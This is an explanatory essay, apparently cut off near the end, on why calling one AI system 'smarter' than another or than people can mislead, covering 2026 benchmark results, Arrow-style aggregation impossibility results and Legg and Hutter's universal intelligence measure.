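# Why "smarter" can mislead as a description of AI capability

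## What people mean when they call an AI system smarter

People often use "smarter" to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and with people. Developers use it for their newest models, journalists use it for machines that beat human experts, and writers on AI risk use it for a future system that would outperform everyone. Each use places a system on a single scale of intelligence. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such a scale exists for AI, because a system can be far better than people at one kind of task and far worse at another.

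Results from early 2026 on two tests show why it is hard to say whether an AI model is smarter than a person. GPQA is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions on which people from outside the field do about as well as guessing. On its most selective part, GPQA Diamond, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.3% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.3%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that require no schooling. In the original version, which the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. When this version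 was released in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, although members of the public had beaten every game.

People who draw this contrast often add that humans solve ARC puzzles almost perfectly, which overstates human performance. The claim rests partly on two testers who scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,729 people recruited online some of the 800 public tasks, with three attempts at each. The average score was 76% on the easier half and 64% on the harder half, though 790 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person. ARC-AGI-3 has the same gap between what at least someone in a group can solve and what the average person can. Its designers kept a game only if at least two of about ten testers finished it. Across the 25 public games,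 the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

The models' scores measure how efficiently they played, not the share of games they won. The scoring rule divides a typical human's number of moves on a level by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for that level. The gap in March was still enormous, but "100% against 0.5%" compares what a group of people could finish between them with how efficiently a single model played.

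The best model no longer shows this contrast. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 through a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's own software for carrying its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that in one set of runs with that software, the model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. A gap on one test can therefore close in six months, but it is still unclear how to rank a person against a model from March.

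### Benchmarks, domains and profiles

GPQA and ARC-AGI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark's tasks can be a poor sample of its domain, the area of ability they stand for, such as knowledge of chemistry or abstract reasoning. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht called the ARC puzzles "so specific and weird". José Hernández-Orallo, another computer scientist, suspected that they might only test image recognition, since earlier language models could solve similar puzzles once somebody described the grids in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, and 0.4% on the third version a month later. Anyone who took the first score as a measure of abstract reasoning would not have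 expected the second.

A system's capability profile lists its performance in each of many domains, while a scalar measure is a single number for its overall capability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) turns a profile into a scalar measure by testing models on abilities taken from the study of human cognition and combining the results into one score from 0% to 100%. A score of 100% stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Reducing a profile to one number loses information. A system that scores 90 in chemistry and 10 in planning has the same average as one that scores 50 in both, although a chemist would not consider them interchangeable.

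### Three comparisons behind one word

People most often use "smarter" to compare a new model with an older one, and the word tends to be accurate in that case. Google DeepMind published 19 scores for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model scored higher on 17, tied on one and scored half a point lower on one. Calling it smarter leaves out little except the size of the gains. The word is less accurate for comparing models from rival developers, as a few of the same results show.

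| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 91.9% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract grid puzzles | 31.1% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 76.2% | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that combine images and text | 81.0% | 80.5% | 73.9% |
| GDPval-AA | Expert tasks, on a points rating | 1195 | 1317 | 1606 |

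Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 on puzzles and images but trails it by nearly 300 points on expert tasks. Which model counts as smarter depends on what the speaker wants done.

Whether an AI system is smarter than people depends on which people it is compared with. A model that beats the average online worker on the ARC grids may still score lower than a tester who gets 97%. People and AI systems also have different patterns of strengths and weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* described the AI systems of 2025 as "narrower than well-educated humans overall but far smarter on some specific tasks", where "smarter" means only more skilled at a given task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this mixture of superhuman and subhuman performance "strange intelligence". They warn against reading too much into a bizarre mistake, since people fall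 for optical illusions and are not considered stupid for it.

In its strongest sense, "smarter" describes a machine that does not exist yet. In an early and influential example, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design still better machines, which is the idea behind what people now call the intelligence explosion. In a 2014 definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

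Neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's uses a single scale. Both compare machines with humans across separate domains, so a reader could accept either and still believe that intelligence has many dimensions. Good's is stricter because the machine must far surpass the cleverest person alive in every intellectual activity. Bostrom's requires it to outperform humans in nearly every domain, but doesn't specify whose interests determine which domains count. His account of how AI might progress, however, needs a single quantity that rises, because a system starts below "the human baseline", reaches it and later matches all of humanity combined.

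### Kelly's complaint and a reply

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says nobody can, because science has measures for many types of thinking but none that covers them all. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. A calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. Kelly also cites the engineering maxim that no design can be the best on every dimension at once, and concludes that a general-purpose mind will be worse than specialised ones at their specialities.

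The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that Kelly had conflated two claims. Intelligence may well have many dimensions, but it does not follow that "smarter" is meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is plainly better at it than Felten because each of them is better than him at every one of those skills.

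Felten is right about the logic, and Kelly partly concedes it. Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than people do, and that prediction would be empty if the comparison were meaningless. The engineer's maxim is also weaker than it looks, because a general-purpose AI could always lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player.

A commenter on Felten's post raised a better objection, asking whether we understand intelligence as well as we understand the skills a centre fielder needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point. They argue that there are many possible goals and environments, and that no weighted list of them has a better claim than its rivals to be the right one. An overall score is then one of many plausible composites. This is a serious problem when two systems are close or each is better at different things, but much less of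 one when one system is better at everything anyone would think to list.

### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "general intelligence", which AI researchers and psychologists use differently. In AI it usually means success at a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and a system can have more or less of it. This breadth is separate from skill. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes an earlier Google DeepMind framework that requires both high capability and high generality.

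Psychologists who study test scores instead mean the general factor, or g, the single statistical variable that best summarises a set of positively correlated test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g captures what the scores share. It describes differences between test-takers. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, their scores would not vary or correlate, so there would be no g, even though they could all still plan a journey, learn a language and mend a roof.

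An essay in The New Atlantis conflates the two. It endorses Kelly's case against general-purpose minds, then infers that AI research will suffer from "its commitment to g", which it treats as another name for general intelligence. In support, it cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's attack on ranking people by a single number. But researchers who want a machine that can do many things are not committed to g, because their machine might consist of fifty separate modules with nothing in common. Even if Gould's objection to ranking people is sound, it has no bearing on whether anyone can build such a machine.

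People can also overestimate machines by inferring general intelligence from test scores. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this doesn't show the models have human-level general intelligence, even if IQ tests measure general intelligence in people. At best, skill at IQ puzzles goes along with some broader abilities in humans, and a machine with a different architecture may have the skill without those abilities.

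Measurements from 2026 suggest that "smarter" can either summarize the differences between systems or hide important ones, even when comparing only AI models. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for several AI systems and found that they shared broadly similar strengths, such as language, and weaknesses, such as action planning, but differed in overall level. "Smarter" conveys most of the difference between systems like these. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that a public index of general capability accounted for 85% of the variance in models' teamwork scores. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Argon on the index, at 53.4 to 52.6, and 11 points lower as a teammate.

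## Ranking systems that are better at some things and worse at others

"Smarter", like "healthier", combines several comparisons into one. If one person has a stronger heart but worse joints than another, which of them is healthier overall depends on how much hearts and joints count. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call such words multidimensional. A speaker needs an aggregation rule to turn standings in several domains into one overall ranking. People say "healthier" without agreeing on a rule, and they usually understand each other. Four invented AI systems show how far the same is true of "smarter".

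| System | Maths | Coding | Social judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 95 | 92 | 93 | 93.3 |

### Ranking without weights

One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. D dominates A, B and C, so we can call D the smartest of the four without deciding how much maths matters relative to coding. The sizes of the gaps don't matter either. A new marking scheme for coding could change D's two-point lead over C to twenty points or a fraction of a point, and D would still dominate C as long as the order stayed the same.

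Dominance gives only a partial ranking, however. It puts D at the top and leaves A, B and C unranked, because each of them is better than each of the others at something. It also becomes rarer as the list of domains grows. If scores in different domains were unrelated and never tied, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three domains, but only once in 512 times with ten. (Abilities that rise and fall together make dominance more common.)

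One system doesn't dominate another if it is even slightly worse at one thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats its predecessor on almost every test but doesn't dominate it, because it scored half a point lower on MMMU-Pro. If "smarter" required dominance, we couldn't call even Gemini 3.1 Pro smarter than its predecessor. For this reason, D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that dominance is all people mean by words like "healthier".

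### Majorities and weights

Ranking AI systems by counting the domains in which one beats another can fail to produce a consistent order. Suppose systems A, B and C are compared on maths, coding and social judgement. A beats B at maths and coding, B beats C at maths and social judgement, and C beats A at coding and social judgement. Each wins one comparison by two domains to one, so A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

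The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in 1785, with three voters in place of the three domains. A cycle makes the choice depend on the order in which people compare the options. If a company compares two of the three systems and then compares the winner with the third, the third will win, whichever two it compares first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this problem through later work on voting.

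Weighted averages never produce cycles, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can change the ranking. With weights of 0.5 for maths, 0.3 for coding and 0.2 for social judgement, A scores 69, ahead of B with 57 and C with 54. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, B leads these three with 69 and A comes last. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, C leads them with 69. D scores between 92.9 and 93.7 under all three sets of weights, so it ranks above the others each time.

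Even equal weights depend on how someone has divided up the domains. Suppose the test's designers split maths into algebra, geometry and probability, and each system does as well in all three as it did in maths. There are now five domains, and equal weights give A 72, B 60 and C 48. The systems haven't changed, but maths now makes up three fifths of the score instead of one third, without anyone openly saying that it matters more.

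Even people who agree on the domains and the weights can disagree about how to combine the scores. A fifth system, E, scores 55 in everything. A has the higher average, 60 to 55. An equally simple rule is to multiply the three scores and take the cube root. Under that rule E is ahead, 55 to 54.5, because A's 30 in social judgement lowers its result more than it lowers its average.

### Arrow's theorem

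In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about every possible way of combining voters' preferences. D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt it to adjectives by replacing voters with domains and candidates with the things being compared. Their version has six conditions, each of which sounds reasonable for "smarter".

| Condition | What an aggregation rule has to do | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
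| Ordinal scales without comparability | Use only the order of the systems within each domain | Weighted averages |
| Weak ordering | Rank every pair, allowing ties but no cycles | Majority comparison; dominance |
| Unrestricted domain | Work for any combination of scores | A rule that works only if abilities rise together |
| Weak Pareto | Put a system higher if it is better in every domain | Counting the domains in which a system reaches a pass mark |
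| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Compare two systems by their own scores alone | Points for each system beaten |
| Non-dictatorship | Let no single domain always decide | Ranking by maths |

The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that a person is intelligent if they reach the threshold on enough dimensions, and at least as intelligent as another person if they reach it on at least as many. Suppose two systems, D and E, both score above a threshold of 50 in all three domains, but D scores about 40 points higher than E in each. Sassoon's proposal would rank them as equally intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject the proposal because of results like this.

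A leaderboard that averages models' ranks across tests is in effect awarding a point for each system a model beats on each test. A, B and C are tied at three points each. Suppose a weaker model, F, joins them with scores of 70, 50 and 20. A beats F in all three domains, C in two and B in one, so the order becomes A, C, B. Adding F has broken the tie, although the test scores of A, B and C have not changed.

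Arrow proved that no rule can meet all six conditions if there are at least three things to rank and a finite number of domains. If "smarter" had to meet them all, the word would be incoherent. People could say that one system was smarter than another in some respect, but never overall.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most multidimensional adjectives, since people use them successfully without restricting themselves to a single dimension. Such use is good evidence that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails for "healthier". It is weaker evidence for "smarter" applied to machines, because people learned to use the word by comparing people, whose abilities may be easier to combine. Each condition therefore needs to be checked separately for machines.

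If we drop the requirement that a ranking be complete and free of cycles, we can use either majority comparison or dominance. Proofs show that each is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of further conditions. Both lists require every domain to count equally. In an election, fairness to voters is a reason for equal weight, but domains such as coding are not owed fairness, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden set both proofs aside.

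Another solution is to restrict the profiles that a rule has to handle. D'Ambrosio and Hedden say this might work for "intelligent", since someone is unlikely to have extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning. The economist Duncan Black found a restriction that ensures majority comparison gives a ranking without cycles when the number of voters is odd. For three systems without ties, the restriction is that one of them never comes last. A, B and C don't meet it, because each comes last once. If B's coding score rose from 30 to 70, B would never be last, and majority comparison would rank the systems B, C, A.

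Excluding odd profiles to avoid the impossibility results is least promising for AI. A profile too odd to worry about in a person may be ordinary in a machine, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to have such profiles. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also note that many weaker versions of the unrestricted-domain condition still lead to impossibility results.

They think it more promising to let the rule use the sizes of the gaps. Arrow's ordinal condition treats A's 30-point lead over B in maths the same as a one-point lead, whereas cardinal scores record how far apart the two systems are. The economist Amartya Sen proved that cardinal scores alone don't solve the problem. The rule also needs a way to compare gaps across domains, so that it makes sense to ask whether 30 points of maths make up for 30 points of coding. With cardinal scores and a way to compare them, weighted averages satisfy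 all of Arrow's other conditions, provided that no single domain gets all the weight. But there are infinitely many sets of weights, and the theorem doesn't show which to choose.

Grading can avoid Arrow's impossibility result with less information. Examiners could grade each system as poor, competent or expert in each domain, then rank the systems by their middle grade. This method satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. A, B and C would each have one high, one middling and one low grade, so they would tie, and D would rank above them. The method works only if each grade means the same thing in every domain. If "expert" is a much tougher standard in coding than in social judgement, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

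### Mixing kinds of scale

Tests of different abilities often produce different kinds of measurement. Suppose maths and coding scores are ratings, where the gaps between scores are meaningful but zero is arbitrary, while the only evidence on social judgement is a panel's ranking of the systems from best to worst. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) examines Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem about such mixtures. Khmelnitskaya works on social choice, the mathematical study of group decisions.

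Khmelnitskaya's theorem applies when the domains fall into two or more groups, each with its own kind of scale, and nobody can compare amounts across groups. Several of its conditions resemble Arrow's. A ranking rule has to work for any combination of scores, produce a complete ranking without cycles, compare systems by their scores alone, and put a system higher if it is better at everything. The rule also has to be continuous, so that a small enough change in the scores never overturns a clear lead, and it has to give the same ranking if someone converts a group's scores to another unit.

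Any rule that meets these conditions bases the whole ranking on one group of domains and ignores the others, even for breaking ties. If amounts cannot be compared across the domains in that group either, a single domain decides the ranking. "Smarter overall" would then mean "better at maths", or "better at coding", or "better at social judgement", and the other two would never affect the ranking. Hedden and Nebel ask in what sense those two would be dimensions of the concept.

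If we drop continuity, the other domains can matter a little. For example, maths could come first, with coding and social judgement as tie-breakers. But then a system that scored 91 in maths and zero in everything else would outrank A. More complicated rules avoid giving one domain this kind of priority, but Hedden and Nebel show that these rules also have strange consequences.

Their main reply is to the condition about units. Khmelnitskaya's framework contains only numbers, so it cannot distinguish a change of units from a real change in ability, and the condition requires the same ranking after either. Suppose that every coding score doubles, which gives A 120 and B 60. If only the marking scheme has changed, the ranking should stay the same, just as nobody becomes heavier when the scales switch from pounds to kilograms. But if A's advantage in coding has really doubled, it seems right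 that A, which was level with B under equal weights, is now ahead by 240 points to 210.

Hedden and Nebel replace the bare numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as "5 kilograms" instead of "5". Changing the units then makes no difference to what is described, and the condition becomes the much stronger claim that certain real changes in ability can never affect the ranking. They accept that this may be true of some concepts, such as "bigger", but see little reason to believe it in general. Without this claim, many ranking rules satisfy all the other conditions. For example, one could pick a reference amount in each domain, express each system's ability relative to that amount, and add up the results.

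Hedden and Nebel's reply is a convincing answer to Khmelnitskaya's theorem, and it also works against Arrow's. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether A is smarter than B, because picking the reference amounts is another way of picking the weights. The reply allows too many possible rules for deciding which system is smarter, although the theorem had seemed to rule out every rule worth having, and Hedden and Nebel don't recommend any particular one.

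### An argument against any single scale

For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, having too many rules is the problem. They reject what they call linear models of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. Their argument has six steps:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
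2. A system can be good at achieving one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at achieving another kind elsewhere.
3. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments.
4. There is no definitive way to sort them into kinds or to weight the kinds.
5. So nobody can count the dimensions of intelligence, or weigh them against each other, without being arbitrary.
6. Where abilities correlate only weakly, reducing them to one scale also throws away a huge amount of information.

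The second and third steps are hard to deny. The first is a definition, similar to several that AI researchers use. A critic could reject it by claiming that intelligence is a single capacity behind performance in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that such a capacity, if scientists could measure it, would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that it exists.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone who lists every type of task, gives each a weight, measures a system on all of them and arrives at an intelligence level of 3.56. They argue that some other model, about as plausible, would always give a very different result. They don't think restricting the list to tasks that people care about solves the problem, because those tasks are a small and self-serving sample. People can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins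 by echolocation, and a dolphin that judged us by such tests would be as unfair as a person who judged a chess program by its ability to find city hall. The example of splitting maths into three also supports their argument, because it shows that people have to choose a list of domains before they can argue about weights.

Their paper builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant systems", which are far better than people at some things and clearly worse at others. Schneider told Big Think that today's systems fit this description. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2026) contrasts savant systems with artificial general intelligence. Compared with a person who scores 60 in all three domains, A, B and C are savant systems and D is not.

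Schneider uses the idea to correct the common assumption that AI will become like a normal human across the board before it surpasses us. Chatbots already exceed people in so many ways that developers would have to make them worse to give them a human profile. A system could go from A's profile to D's without ever resembling the person who scores 60 in everything, so anyone waiting for that resemblance as a warning would miss the change.

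That point is compatible with a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a system moving from below human level to above it would still have to pass a level equal overall to a human's, just as every climber passes the three-quarter mark of a mountain, whatever the path. Schneider's argument requires only uneven profiles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also claim that the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, and that claim requires the fourth step.

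### Vague comparisons

Even if the fourth step is true and no set of weights is uniquely right, there can still be overall rankings. D comes first under every set of weights, so its position doesn't depend on which set is used. The 3.56 example shows that the number is arbitrary, but two models can produce very different numbers and still give the same order.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that dominance almost never happens in real life, because with enough kinds of goals on the list, D is bound to be worse than A at something. But systems can sometimes be ranked without dominance. Suppose D's social judgement falls from 93 to 85, below B's 90. B now leads by 5 points in social judgement, and D leads by 35 in maths and 62 in coding. B has the higher weighted score only if social judgement gets more than seven-eighths of the total weight. Anyone who thinks no single ability deserves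 that much weight can still call D smarter than B.

The ranking of the two Gemini models also depends on the weight each benchmark gets. Across GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-2, SWE-Bench Verified and MMMU-Pro, the older model has the higher weighted average only if MMMU-Pro gets more than about 83% of the weight.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think multidimensional comparisons work roughly this way. In any conversation, the admissible aggregation rules are those that the context doesn't exclude. "D is smarter than B" is definitely true if it is true under all the admissible rules, definitely false if it is false under all of them, and vague if it is true under some and false under others. "A is smarter than B" is vague in most conversations, because the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and the weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 are both reasonable.

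An older view treats such cases as gaps in the ranking. Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, imagines that Sue is better than Dick at manipulating numbers but worse at manipulating people. Klein argues that if both abilities matter and there is no accepted way to weigh them, "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. If the ranking is incomplete, neither of them is at least as clever as the other, whereas on the view D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour, one of them is, but it is indeterminate which.

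D'Ambrosio and Hedden's main evidence for vagueness is that these comparisons behave like "tall" and "bald", which have no sharp boundaries. Suppose system A is slightly worse than system B at coding (25 to 30) and social judgement (85 to 90). B scores 60 at maths, and A's maths score rises from 0 to 100 one point at a time. At the start, B is better at all three. By the end, A is 40 points better at maths and still only slightly worse at the other two, and most people would call it smarter. There seems to be no single point where A becomes smarter than B.

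The reason is that the ranking depends on how much weight maths gets. If maths deserves half the weight, the new system ties with B when it scores 65 in maths. If maths deserves a fifth, it ties at 80. So if every weight between a fifth and a half is reasonable, the new system is definitely less smart than B below 65 and definitely smarter above 80, but between those scores there is no fact about which is smarter. For a similar reason, it would be a mistake to call A and B "equally smart" because they have the same average. If they were exactly equal, one extra point in maths would make A smarter, but it wouldn't settle anyone's doubts about which is smarter.

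Whether the unclear cases are vague or are gaps makes little practical difference, and "smarter" is meaningful on either account. Klein's sentence about Sue is clearly true when only skill with numbers matters in the conversation, and clearly false when only skill with people matters.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", although they think there is no uniquely correct way to count tasks and environments. They are right, and the same reasoning allows calling one system smarter than another when nearly every plausible weighting ranks it higher. But their argument rules out precise overall scores, and therefore most claims about how much smarter one system is than another.

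Which weightings count as plausible is still disputed. If all of them do, including one that gives weight only to echolocation, then only cases of dominance have a definite ranking. The more a speaker's purpose narrows the range of weightings, the more pairs of systems have a definite order. A range based on human purposes is anthropocentric, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say, but someone who wants to know which system could run a chemistry laboratory has a good reason to give echolocation no weight.

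## Definitions of intelligence meant to cover every task

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale would fail if somebody found a non-arbitrary way to weight every kind of task. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to find one in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula whose weights come from the theory of computation, so nobody has to decide whether maths matters more than social judgement.

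### Universal intelligence

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The agent: a rule that picks each action from everything observed so far |
| $\mu$ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| $E$ | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| $V_\mu^\pi$ | The total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$ |
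| $K(\mu)$ | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ |
| $\Upsilon(\pi)$ | The agent's universal intelligence |

The rewards set the agent's goal in each environment. A chess environment, for example, gives a reward for winning. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight and adds up the results. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much.

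Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but the next number it gives is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents that also prefer simpler rules.

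Some of the resulting rankings are surprising. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that records which action has led to the highest reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit easy patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they speculate that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses.

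AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore tries to build a practical test that approximates the score.

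The weights are a more serious problem than the computing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe. Giving simple environments more weight when measuring an agent requires a further argument, and someone who wants a system to run a hospital has no obvious reason to accept such an argument.

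### The choice of reference machine

Weighting by simplicity also requires choosing a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe a chess environment in one line, while another may need several pages. Legg and Hutter measure $K$ on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines.

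Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine, the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the card game takes 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are reversed.

| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score when the maze is simpler | Score when the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
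| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2625 | 0.4875 |

P's first score is half of 0.9 plus an eighth of 0.2. P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q is more intelligent on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes.

A standard theorem limits how much $K$ can differ between reference machines. Any reference machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to $K$, however complicated the environment. A fixed addition hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string of digits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula $K$ is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as both machines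 were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that on some machines AIXI scores close to zero while the best possible score is close to one. They take AIXI's first action and construct an environment in which it leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that always does nothing, there is a machine on which it comes arbitrarily close to the top score.

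AIXI also uses a reference machine to form its expectations, and a bad one can cripple it. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. AIXI then sticks to the routine unless it expects very little reward from it, so it never finds out that it was wrong about what would happen if it departed.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their theorems don't show that two sensible machines would disagree about any pair of systems that people want to compare. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to allow only those that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Requiring short translations would also give little protection against bad machines. One of them needs only ten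 extra bits to run the good machine's programs, yet it still makes AIXI stick to its routine whenever the expected reward from doing so is more than a thousandth of the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents would ever act differently, some environment leads up to that moment, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. If one agent did dominate another, no set of weights could put the dominated agent ahead, so the choice of machine would be irrelevant. Since none does, a measure that covers every possible task depends on its weights for every comparison.

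### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that critics of general-purpose AI often cite a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. These resemble Kelly's engineering maxim that no design can be best at everything, but unlike the maxim, they have been proved.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. They assumed that there are finitely many points and finitely many possible values, and they didn't count repeat visits to the same point. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, any number of tests $m$ and any sequence of results $d$, they proved that

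$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function $f$. Averaged over all functions, then, both algorithms have the same chance of getting any particular sequence of results. They must also have the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on those results. One of the two can be random guessing.

For example, suppose there are three boxes, and each either contains a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes to look for a coin. Two players both start with box 1. If it is empty, one opens box 2 next and the other opens box 3.

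| Arrangements | Finds a coin by trying box 2 next | Finds a coin by trying box 3 next |
|---|---|---|
| The four in which boxes 1 and 2 match | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The four in which boxes 1 and 2 differ | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

If all eight arrangements are equally likely, the player learns nothing about the other boxes from finding the first one empty, and no strategy beats any other. If the player knows that boxes 1 and 2 always match, then after finding box 1 empty, it is better to try box 3 than box 2.

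Igel and Toussaint proved that all search algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that contain the same values in a different order are equally likely, a result that *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) restates. In the box example, this means that if only one of the three boxes holds a coin, it is equally likely to be any of them, and the same is true if only one box is empty.

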